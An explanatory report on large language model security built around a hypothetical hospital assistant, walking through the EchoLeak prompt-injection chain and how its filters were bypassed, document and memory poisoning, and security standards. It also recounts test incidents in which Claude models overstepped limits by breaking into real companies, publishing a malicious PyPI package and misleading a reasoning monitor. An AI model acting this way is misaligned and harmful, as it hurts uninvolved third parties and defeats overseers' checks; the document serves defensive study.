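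David C recommends a design rule from an online discussion between two programmers. When an LLM processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's own. An unknown doctor outside the hospital has no right to search patient records, so the assistant should lose that ability while it handles the doctor's letter. This rule would have stopped the leak of the politician's diagnosis. It would also make the assistant less useful, since answering a referral properly often requires the patient's history. The hospital could get around this by having the nurse choose the patient first and letting an ordinary program supply that one record.

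### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Many security engineers assume that prompt injection is a new version of SQL injection, which they have known how to prevent for years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a hospital website asks for a patient's surname and pastes the answer into a database command. Someone who types SQL instead of a surname may be able to retrieve every record. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

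This remedy works because a database handles commands and data differently. David C argues that an LLM makes no such distinction, because it only ever predicts the next token. Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to prioritize genuine instructions, and mark which text is data. In David C's view, all of these try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore considers it a strong possibility, though not proven, that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy.

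Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of malicious letters. If an attacker sends 200 letters and each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A real attacker would also learn from failures and reword the letters, so the true figure could be higher. David C says blocking known phrases is an especially weak defense because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

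David C therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, and to use ordinary code outside the LLM to limit what the system can do. Developers should ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to each connected tool. If the result would be unacceptable, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the job. Logs also help, because attackers usually need several tries, and a series of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

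The methods David C criticises still have some use. Marking outside text makes injection harder, and David C recommends it. But a hospital should treat such a method like a spam filter, which only reduces the number of bad messages, and keep its other safeguards in place.

The history of SQL injection is a reason to secure LLMs soon. Programmers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. A decade of leaks led to better default settings. David C fears that protection for LLMs will be similarly delayed and that the eventual remedy won't be as good.

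### EchoLeak, one step at a time

EchoLeak was a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails, files and chats to answer questions. Aim Security found the flaws in January 2025 and reported them privately to Microsoft, which fixed them on its own servers in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, states that both companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against a customer.

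An outsider could start the attack just by emailing an employee, who did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could fetch the email along with internal documents and include confidential details in a web address in its answer. The employee's browser would then contact that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

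The chain passes through all five areas of large model security:

| What happened | Area | What let it through | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious email entered the mailbox that Copilot searches | Data | A classifier for injections took it for business mail | Leaving outside mail out of searches about internal matters |
| Copilot fetched the email together with internal files | Application | Trusted and untrusted text went into one input | Answering from only one kind of source at a time |
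| The LLM followed the email and picked out sensitive details | Model | The LLM did not separate the email from the employee's request | Marking outside text as untrusted, which makes this less likely |
| The answer contained those details inside a web address | Content | A filter missed one way of writing links | Removing every address that is not on an approved list |
| The employee's browser tried to load the address as an image | Application | The chat window loaded images automatically | Asking the employee before loading anything from outside |
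| A trusted Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker | System | The list of permitted sites was too generous | A shorter list, or a relay that accepts only signed addresses |

No single area covers the whole chain, though some of these labels are debatable. For instance, a mail administrator might put the first step under system security because the email came through the company's mail server.

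Microsoft had installed safeguards at several of these points, and each failed for a different reason. The classifier failed because the email was worded as a request to its human recipient. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), an account by one of Aim's researchers, explains that good examples for training such classifiers are scarce and that injections can take almost any tone or subject. The link filter had a more familiar flaw, because its programmers had not allowed for every way of writing a link. The restriction on outside images blocked the researchers until they found a permitted service that would fetch outside addresses for them.

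Engineers can close the last gap completely, as they can with most ordinary web flaws. That would have stopped this version of EchoLeak, but the LLM would still have followed instructions in emails from strangers. Ravia's team found two Microsoft services that could send the data out. The first required the employee to accept an invitation, so the team kept looking until they found one that didn't. If Microsoft had blocked only the second, attackers could still have used the first.

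The email also told Copilot not to cite it as a source, giving compliance as the reason. An employee who saw the answer would have noticed a missing image at most. If a program, rather than the LLM, had listed every document Copilot fetched, it would have left a trace for investigators, even if it didn't prevent the leak.

Reddy and Gujral mapped eight safeguards to the steps of the attack. Strict limits on which sites the browser can contact, and a relay for signed addresses, would stop both the automatic image loading and the final leak. Requiring a person to approve the use of outside content would help at nearly every step, but it adds work for people who receive hundreds of emails a week. Scanning outgoing text for links and personal data did worst, with no step marked as blocked. These are informed predictions, because they did not reproduce the attack or test the safeguards.

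They also write that strictly separating trusted from untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak, but they mark this method as failing against the final leak in their table. David C's argument helps explain why the method is hard to rate. Separation could mean putting labels around the email, which the LLM can still ignore. It could also mean that the program never puts outside emails and internal files into the same input, in which case the attack fails because there is nothing to steal.

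In a post with the same title as Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. These products all combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The hospital's assistant needs patient records, and letters from strangers arrive daily, so it is probably easiest to restrict how data can be sent out. The hospital could turn off automatic images and outside links in the assistant's answers. But the nurse's reply to the referral could also carry data out, so someone would still need to check it.

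Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take real data from a commercial AI system. Researchers demonstrated the attack, so it shows that the chain worked but gives little evidence of how often criminals manage anything similar. Ravia reports that no setting available to customers could have prevented EchoLeak.

### Poisoned documents and lasting memories

An injected instruction works only if the assistant reads it. In a typical RAG system, a program cuts each document into pieces and converts each piece into a long list of numbers that represents its subject. It converts the user's question the same way, then fetches the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. An instruction injected into a letter about knee surgery will rarely reach the model when a doctor asks about asthma, so an attacker has to manipulate the search as well as the model.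 In EchoLeak, Ravia's team wrote a long email that touched on many common office subjects, which made Copilot fetch it for a wider range of questions. They did not know the details of Microsoft's search system.

A poisoned document can do harm without containing an instruction. If somebody changes a dose in a guideline from 5 to 50 milligrams, the assistant may repeat the new figure while working exactly as the vendor intended. An injection detector would find nothing, and the nurse would see an answer with a respectable source. Unlike poisoned training data, this fault disappears as soon as the old guideline is restored. An outdated guideline can do the same harm without an attacker, which is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list freshness checks among the safeguards for RAG, along with approved sources and labels showing where each document came from.

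An agent's memory makes the fault last longer. If the malicious letter causes the assistant to save a false note, the note will remain after staff delete the letter. It will also look more trustworthy than the letter, because the assistant wrote it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn about memory that crosses from one user to another, which in a hospital could carry one doctor's false note into another doctor's work.

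Keeping each user's memory separate limits how far a fault can spread. If the program also records the source of every note, staff who discover a bad letter can find and delete everything the assistant saved while reading it. Without such records, the safest remedy may be to erase the assistant's whole memory, including the useful parts.

### From the machines to the model and its data

Attackers often need no knowledge of AI to exploit faults that start in infrastructure. In March 2026 attackers stole an API key from METR, an AI evaluation organisation. They used the key, a kind of password that lets programs use a model over the internet, to run public models, and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit (METR, 2026). In May METR noticed attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes nobody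 obtained sensitive information in either incident and describes both as near misses.

The harm a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the system it opens. A key to a model alone lets the thief run up a bill, while a key to the hospital's assistant could let the thief ask about patients, using the assistant's own access to their records. The model would answer as it would for a nurse, since refusal training teaches it to recognise dangerous requests, not stolen keys.

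A missing login can expose data, model and system together. In February 2025, when Chinese companies and government departments were rushing to install DeepSeek's models, the security company 奇安信 (2025) reported that 88.9 percent of privately deployed models were open on the internet without any login. According to the company, strangers could use the models freely, might obtain data or interrupt the service, and in some cases could delete the model files. The figure comes from an internet scan, which can't detect models that their owners have properly hidden, so the share among all private installations was probably lower.

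Attackers can also use datasets to break into machines. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed an AI-driven intrusion into part of its production systems. According to Beardslee's *Episode II*, a malicious dataset led to code running on a machine that processes data, and the intruder then collected credentials and reached internal systems. The dataset did damage before any training took place, because the software that read it could also run code, whereas people usually worry that a bad dataset will spoil a model trained on it.

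OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. In cases like this, a model is both the intruder and something that needs protection.

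The Chinese security company 360 warns that several products may inherit one flaw from the framework they are built on, and that similar designs can reproduce the same weakness even in separate projects. It examined OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, and ten products derived from it, and found 23 separate flaws, at least 12 of them serious, according to 财经网's *360发布AI安全报告* (2026). It also found 13 previously unknown flaws in Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, whose developers had confirmed 12 of them and repaired five by the time of the report. The flaws included ways to bypass logins, ways to run commands remotely and prompt injection. The article is company publicity and 360 sells tools for finding flaws, but the developers' confirmations give the Flowise results some outside support.

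An assistant's network traffic can reveal information even without a break-in. Assistants usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but generally leaves the size and timing of each piece visible, and these depend partly on the text. An observer on the network could record the patterns for many known questions and compare them with a hospital doctor's traffic to guess the subject. The observer would not see the answer's text, but the subject alone may be sensitive. The operator can blur the pattern by sending larger batches or adding meaningless padding, though this slows the response or uses more bandwidth. Retraining the model or restricting the assistant's tools would not help.

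### What a count of 281 flaws can show

A public test of large models in China in 2025 found 281 flaws. Of these, 177 were specific to large models, and the other 104, or 37 percent, were conventional flaws also found in ordinary software. A team that looked only for jailbreaks and prompt injections would have missed the conventional flaws, and one that used only conventional scanning tools would probably have missed most of the flaws specific to large models.

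The count gives every flaw the same weight, whether it is an open database or a chatbot that can be talked into swearing, so it does not show that flaws specific to LLMs are more dangerous. It also doesn't measure how often attackers use either kind of flaw. The split depends on what the testers chose to look for, and people invited to test a chatbot are likely to spend much of their time talking to it. By contrast, the advisories collected by Shifat and colleagues came from open-source code and mostly described familiar programming mistakes.

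Counting flaws individually hides how attacks chain them together. The EchoLeak attack combined a prompt injection with a gap in a link filter and an overly broad list of permitted sites. A tester could record it as one LLM-specific flaw, or as one LLM-specific flaw and two conventional ones. An engineer could not tell from either count that the flaws were dangerous mainly in combination.

In 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect registered models and services. National Business Daily reported on 6 December 2026 that the bureau concluded most operators still put their protective effort into reducing wrong outputs from the model. The bureau also found that they had little verifiable control over where outputs and data went or what people used them for. It asked operators to give equal weight to conventional flaws and those specific to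 AI, and warned them against using the special nature of AI to hide neglected security work. The bureau gave no figures, so its findings cannot confirm the 37 percent, but they suggest that companies have reason to worry about the conventional share.

### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found four incidents in which a fault in a test system and a fault in a model both contributed to real intrusions. In each, Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, a standard test of hacking ability in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could search. As is usual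 in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released products.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

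During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install their software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had never targeted, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model's decision therefore led to a supply-chain attack on people with no connection to the test.

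At first, Anthropic blamed the test system more than the models. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information and arguably had good reason to think everything they encountered was simulated. If that were right, correcting the network settings and the instructions would fix most of the problem.

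In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic changed its diagnosis and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic tested the earlier explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run with edited evidence about its surroundings. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but largely carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore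 understand the evidence, but something about the ongoing task affected its interpretation.

Opus 4.7's behaviour fits the first diagnosis even less well, because it recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Better instructions would still have helped, since it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first seemed, because it continued in most reruns.

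Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But isolation would only have hidden the models' recklessness, which Anthropic's tests before release had failed to reveal at this severity. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, which suggests that the behaviour does not depend on a configuration mistake.

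In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true here, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would harm real systems. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, but it has given METR access to the transcripts and to staff for an independent investigation.

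The biased reasoning also affected one of the safeguards. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's filters for released models, which look for hacking, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Its July report had already named simpler checks that would have helped, such as testing every route to the internet before an exercise begins and reading the network logs afterwards.

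## Can each area be protected and assigned separately?

If each of the five areas of large model security has its own team, that team can build and test many of its safeguards separately, especially those that work regardless of what the model writes. Separation works less well for safeguards inside the model, where a measure against one risk can make another worse. Responsibility is even harder to assign, because the organisation that notices a fault often cannot repair it, and the one that can may never hear of it.

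### Safeguards with side effects

Much of the research on this question concerns models simpler than LLMs. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) reviewed the research on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "likely to repay a loan". They compared seven safeguards with eight risks and listed 14 of the 56 combinations as unexplored.

Adversarial training is a safeguard that raises a risk in another area. Engineers train the classifier on inputs slightly altered to fool it, such as a scan with a few changed pixels, so that it learns to resist them. To get these difficult examples right, the classifier memorises more about individual training records, and it then treats those records more differently from new ones. Membership inference relies on that difference, so an outsider can more easily find out whose records the classifier learned from.

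Removing unusual records from the training data protects against poisoning, because poisoned records often look unusual, but it has a similar drawback. Once the most unusual records are gone, a retrained classifier memorises others instead, and people whose records were fairly safe before become easier to identify. Records from minorities may also look unusual because there are few of them, and removing them can make the classifier less accurate for those groups. For example, a hospital's data team could delete letters about a rare disease in this way without realising it had done any harm.

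Differential privacy can also make a classifier less fair. The noise that hides individual records lowers accuracy most for groups with few records, and stronger privacy widens the accuracy gap between groups.

Some safeguards depend on a weakness that other safeguards try to remove. To prove that someone has stolen a model, its owner can plant a watermark during training, usually a set of odd inputs with prearranged answers. Most watermarks are technically a form of data poisoning, carried out by the owner. If the data team made training fully resistant to poisoning, the model would no longer learn the model team's watermark. Some owners instead identify a copied model by its mistakes on deliberately misleading inputs, but adversarial training makes this method less effective.

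Duddu and colleagues suspect that most of these side effects have two related causes, overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It has memorised a record if that one record strongly affects the answer:

Memorisation = chance of the right answer with the record in training − chance without it

If a classifier gets a patient's diagnosis right 90 percent of the time with that patient's record in its training data and 30 percent of the time without it, the record's score is the difference, 0.6. A safeguard that raises this score for some records makes it easier to detect that they were in the training data, even if its designers never considered privacy.

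### Predicting a side effect

This explanation leads to a rough method of prediction. For a given safeguard and risk, Duddu and colleagues look for a factor that connects them, such as how differently the model treats training records and new ones. With +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease, their rule is:

Change in the risk = safeguard's effect on the factor × factor's effect on the risk

Adversarial training makes a model's behavior on training records differ more from its behavior on new ones (+1). A larger difference makes membership inference easier (+1), so adversarial training should raise that risk. If factors have opposing effects, an expert has to judge which matters most.

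They tried the rule on two combinations that nobody had studied. One was the effect of fairness training on data reconstruction, in which an attacker works out a person's confidential details from the model's output. Fairness training reduces the differences between the outputs for different groups (−1), and those differences help reconstruction (+1), so the rule predicts a lower risk of reconstruction.

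The researchers trained a classifier on 15,470 census records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. For fairness, they trained a second network to guess each person's race and sex from the classifier's output, and adjusted the classifier until those guesses were little better than chance. They then used a third network to try to reconstruct each person's details. Its average error rose from 0.85 without the fairness training to 0.95 with it, so the attack was less accurate, as expected from the rule.

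Anyone who already wanted a fair classifier would get this privacy benefit without a further trade-off, but making the classifier fair lowered its accuracy from 84.4 to 78.0 percent. The benefit was clear with ten details per person but disappeared with 20 or 30, because reconstructing that many details was already difficult.

The other test had the opposite result. Companies sometimes publish explanations of a classifier's decisions, showing how much each detail about a person mattered, so that outsiders can check for bias. According to the rule, such explanations should reveal something about the make-up of the training data. An attack using only the explanations tried to tell whether 10 or 50 percent of the people in the training data were women. Guessing would be right half the time. When the classifier used 15 details per person, the attack was right in 65 to 81 percent of tests, depending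 on the kind of explanation. With 35 details, it was right in 50 to 60 percent.

Two correct predictions are encouraging but not a strong test, especially since Duddu and colleagues chose these combinations partly because they already had the software. Their rule often gives no clear answer about poisoning, which shares too few factors with most safeguards. They also note that the connections are correlations and may not be causal.

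### Side effects in LLMs

The rule only partly applies to LLMs. An LLM usually overfits less than a classifier, and it shows memorisation by repeating text from its training data. Duddu and colleagues list training set size and model size as factors that still apply.

Direct evidence is harder to get for LLMs. Researchers can train a small classifier ten times and average the results, but a fair comparison of LLM safeguards needs several large models that differ only in the safeguard. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) compares models that have had safety training, unlearning or differential privacy, and scores them on several risks. Two versions of Llama 2 in the differential privacy group had almost the same toxicity score, 0.134 and 0.132, but scored 0.728 and 0.851 on misuse. A team that tested only for toxicity would have thought the two models interchangeable. This is a good reason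 to test for more risks, but it is weaker evidence that differential privacy caused the difference.

The clearest evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who found that later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in most of the models they tested. Even a vendor that fine-tunes a model for safety, for instance to reduce dosing errors, could lower that risk while weakening the refusals that the developer had trained.

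Compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely might help protect privacy but weaken the model's refusals. Duddu and colleagues list lower precision among the ways to limit memorisation, since a model with less capacity has less room to store individual records. Their argument does not cover refusals, and a good result on the original weights may not carry over to the compressed ones. The vendor should therefore rerun its refusal tests on the compressed files that the hospital will receive.

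Testing every combination of safeguards is usually impractical. Six safeguards that can each be on or off give 2⁶ = 64 versions of the model, each needing a full set of tests. Testing only the version customers will use, on all the main risks and after every change, takes much less work. These tests can reveal a problem, but they don't identify which safeguard caused it.

### Safeguards that work without trusting the model

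The case for separation is much stronger outside the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat deterministic controls as a separate layer from attempts to make the model itself more robust. Such controls are rules in ordinary software that always make the same decision in the same situation, whatever the model has written.

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs. The hospital's software could give the assistant access to a patient's record only while a nurse has that patient's page open. A hidden instruction to fetch another patient's record would then fail even if the model followed it, because the database would block the request.

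Structured tool calls limit what a model can send to a tool. The appointment tool might accept only a date, a patient number and a clinic from a fixed list. An attacker could still cause a wrong booking, but could not hide a diagnosis in one, because the tool has no field for free text. This approach works badly for letters to other doctors, which have to contain free text.

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code. If the assistant writes a small program to calculate kidney function, the sandbox can give that program a copy of the figures it needs but no access to the network or the patient records. A faulty or malicious program might still produce a wrong number, but it could not send anything out or delete a file. This protection depends on the sandbox actually being isolated, and it was not in the tests where Claude reached outside companies.

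Signed files protect the supply chain. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature for the weights and code, and the hospital's server checks it before loading anything. The check fails if anyone has changed even a single character after signing. It can't detect problems that were already in the model before signing, so a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data would pass.

A team can build and test these safeguards without knowing much about neural networks. When the vendor replaces the model's weights, the team can keep the permission rules and the list of clinics unchanged, but it has to redo every test of refusals.

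Specialists need tasks of a manageable size too, since few people can judge annotated medical text, fine-tune an LLM and also configure a hospital network. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker according to what each can reach. For an outsider who can only type prompts, they list limits on the number of requests and filters on the answers. For someone who can alter a web page or a letter, they list approved sources and labels showing where each text came from. For an insider with access to logs and settings, they list audit logs, approval procedures and a rule that no one person controls everything. Each set of defenses could go to a different team.

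However, a single attack can span several areas. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits for an agent to retrieve it, and uses the agent's behaviour to get further access. Three teams, each responsible for one area, might each see only one event that looks harmless.

### Why safe parts can combine unsafely

Suppose three teams have each secured one part of the hospital's assistant, and each part passes its own tests. The document team accepts letters only from registered doctors. The records team limits the search tool to records the assistant's account may read. The messaging team allows messages only to registered doctors.

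An attacker then takes over one doctor's email account and sends a letter with a hidden instruction. The sender is registered, the account is allowed to read the record, and the reply goes to a registered doctor. All three safeguards work as designed, and the diagnosis still reaches the attacker. The hospital wants a patient's data to go only to people treating that patient. No single part can enforce this rule, because none has information about both where the request came from and where the answer is going.

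Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore argue for testing privacy across the whole application. They think most LLM weaknesses are failures to control where information comes from, where it goes, what permissions are attached to it, or what the system remembers. One attack they describe combines several of these failures. A poisoned document carries an instruction disguised with unusual characters, the instruction makes the model reveal its hidden prompt, and the model then calls a tool that has too many permissions.

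The hospital could close this gap with labels that stay attached to the data. Its software would label the letter as outside text and, whenever the model's input included such text, block messages containing details from other patients' records. The three teams could still work separately, but they would have to agree on what the labels mean, and someone would have to test the whole path from letter to reply.

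Teams can also go wrong by relying on something another team never promised. An application programmer might put a password in the model's standing instructions, assuming the model will keep them secret. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating such instructions as settings that an outsider may recover. If the model team assumes this and the programmer does not, the password is exposed even though both did reasonable work.

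Adding layers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because layers can fail together. Suppose a filter on incoming text and a filter on outgoing text each miss 5 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

If the filters learned from the same examples and miss the same attacks, the share is still 5 percent, 20 times as much. Testing each filter separately would give the same results in both cases, so the hospital can tell them apart only by running the same attacks through both filters. Anthropic met a version of this problem when its monitor accepted the reckless model's own account of its surroundings.

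### How four documents divide the duties

If no team can see all the areas of security, someone has to be responsible for all of them together. Four recent documents divide security work in different ways, and none of them is itself a law.

TC260's Framework 3.0 divides its guidelines by activity, from developing models to using applications. Version 1.0, which SESEC published in English, divided them by the kind of person or organisation they addressed. The newer arrangement suits the hospital better, because the hospital helps to build its assistant, runs it and uses it, so it doesn't fit into a single category. Among its general principles, TC260 also calls for clear responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users.

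According to CNR's account of the framework, companies should build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal, and the government should improve rules, standards and monitoring. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped draft the text, told CNR that assessment should combine companies' own checks, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Tang Ning, of an industry alliance, suggested that industry bodies could pass incident reports to users and security firms. This matters when, for example, a hospital and a developer have no contact.

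The framework remains guidance, but its use as a yardstick for regulators gives companies one reason to follow it. Wen Yuheng gave another in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview republished by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, saying that companies that follow it voluntarily may win consumers' trust.

The European standards body ETSI divides the work partly by stage and partly by role. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, has 13 principles in five phases. Nine cover design and development, one covers deployment, two cover maintenance, and one covers disposing of data and models. For each principle, ETSI indicates who is mainly responsible. According to the trade site AI News, the three technical roles are developers, system operators and data custodians. A bank that fine-tunes an open model to detect fraud is both a developer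 and a system operator.

For the assistant, the vendor would be a developer, and the hospital would be the system operator and probably also a data custodian, since it controls the records. The standard's roles show who should do the work, but they don't fully resolve who owns the risk, although AI News writes that the standard does. One organisation can hold several roles, and having the main responsibility for a principle does not determine who must compensate a patient.

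ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. That deadline does not bind companies. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind the standard. The standard may still become influential, since Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its own code of practice on AI cybersecurity to match it.

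The standard is also narrower than large model security. ETSI treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, so a dose that a model invents without an attacker is not its main concern. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into *training* datasets, while TC260's entry on poisoning also covers documents that a running model consults. If the vendor's contract promised protection against "data poisoning", it would cover a malicious referral letter under TC260's definition but not under ETSI's.

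The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to companies much further from the hospital, the developers of models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect society at large. The developers must identify, assess, reduce and report risks throughout the model's lifecycle, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

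This chapter divides responsibility within one company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the relevant measures. Signatories agree to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They also agree to define and document who oversees those risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is sound. The Code is voluntary and helps companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The hospital has no duties under this chapter, and the vendor would normally have none.

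China's newest document of this kind is YD/T 7173-2026, a recommended industry standard on managing the risks of AI systems. CAICT wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and companies, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved it in July 2026, with effect from 1 November. Yicai's *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (2026) reports that it covers both organisations that develop AI and those that apply it. Both need to control risks in eight respects: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability. Accountability includes an independent audit of how a system runs and what it produces.

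The departments that develop or apply the system must grade each risk as severe, high, medium or low. In Yicai's examples, a limited financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk, while stopping essential business or leaking key data is a severe one. These examples concern harm to organisations. One leaked diagnosis might count as minor damage to the hospital's reputation even if it ends the patient's career, so the hospital would need to judge the effect on the patient separately.

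| Document | How it divides duties | Where the hospital fits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | By activity: developing, building and deploying, running, using | Mostly running and using | Guidance since September 2026 |
| EN 304 223 | By phase and technical role | System operator, probably data custodian | Voluntary standard; national deadline was 30 September 2026 |
| Safety and Security chapter | By level inside the developer's company | Nowhere | Voluntary code that supports a binding law |
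| YD/T 7173-2026 | One set of eight requirements for developers and organisations that apply AI | Organisation that applies AI | Recommended standard, effective 1 November 2026 |

The documents all cover the lifecycle, but a company cannot simply combine them. Under the European standard, the hospital can look up who is mainly responsible for a principle. YD/T 7173-2026 lists abilities that both the hospital and the vendor should have, leaving them to decide who does what. CAICT acknowledges that traditional management arrangements fit AI poorly and that the industry needs one overall framework. Yicai reports the same problem inside companies, where technical work and management remain disconnected.

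Binding duties come from elsewhere, and they don't follow the five areas either. A guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains when a generative AI service in China must deal with the internet regulator. If a service for the public could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the authorities. A provider that directly calls a model someone else has already filed registers instead. Like the national standard for public services, these rules probably would not cover the assistant for staff, so the hospital could put it on the wards without a regulator examining it.

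Hospitals in China have some guidance of their own. Shenzhen's health commission mentions an expert consensus on deploying DeepSeek in medical institutions, led by a medical research institute and published in March 2025. The commission also cites ethical norms from 2021 with 18 requirements for managing, developing, supplying and using AI. An expert consensus can help a hospital plan, but a patient cannot easily sue over it.

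### Who answers for the leaked diagnosis?

The referral letter with the hidden instruction shows how these duties apply in practice. The table breaks the leak into parts and assumes that the hospital is in China and runs the vendor's version of an open-weight model.

| Part of the fault | Who can detect it | Who can repair it | Who is legally answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text enters the document collection | The hospital, by comparing the visible page with the text its software extracts | The hospital | The sender, if anyone can identify them; the hospital, for protecting its records |
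| The model obeys the letter | The vendor, by testing with malicious letters. Gap: the developer never sees the hospital's logs | The vendor or developer, partly. Gap: nobody has a complete remedy | Gap: none of the four documents decides who compensates the patient for a model's weakness |
| The account can read an unrelated record | The hospital or the vendor, by checking permissions | The vendor, if the software cannot limit access to one patient; otherwise the hospital | The hospital, towards the patient. Gap: the vendor's share depends on the contract |
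| The diagnosis leaves in a reply | The nurse, or a program that looks for other patients' details | The hospital, for future replies. Gap: nobody can take back the one already sent | The hospital |

The hospital appears often in the last column because China's Personal Information Protection Law places the main duty on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal information. A vendor that only processes the data on the hospital's behalf has narrower duties, but a court might still hold it partly responsible, depending on what the vendor promised and knew.

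The hospital is therefore responsible for a leak whose hardest cause to fix lies in a model it did not train and cannot properly inspect. It can limit the damage through permissions, which is the best reason to spend money there first. Repairing the model takes longer, because the hospital would have to report the letter to the vendor, which would have to pass it on to the developer. Even if the developer then released a better model, the vendor would need to repeat its fine-tuning and tests before the hospital could install anything. One weakness of open models that TC260 lists is that there is no way to update every copy at once.

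If the hospital used a closed model, the gap would be in a different place. The developer could repair the service for all customers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, so the hospital would get repairs sooner. But it would know less about the system it relied on. TC260 notes that a closed model's developer designs the safety mechanisms alone, that outsiders find them hard to audit, and that users cannot adjust them.

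A contract can close some of these gaps. The hospital could require the vendor to report known weaknesses within a fixed number of days, pass serious ones on to the developer, and test each new version on the letters that caused trouble before, with personal details removed. The contract could also state who pays if the software gives the assistant wider access than the hospital asked for. And it could give one person on each shift the authority to switch off the assistant's messaging immediately, without first working out which area the fault belongs to.

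## Should safety and security share one definition?

Researchers disagree about whether accidents, attacks and misuse should share one term, as they do in large model security, or be split between two. The person who switches off the assistant's messaging does not need to know whether an attacker or an honest mistake caused the trouble, but the people who investigate afterwards do, because the cause affects what they look for and whom they inform.

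### Two terms, divided by intent

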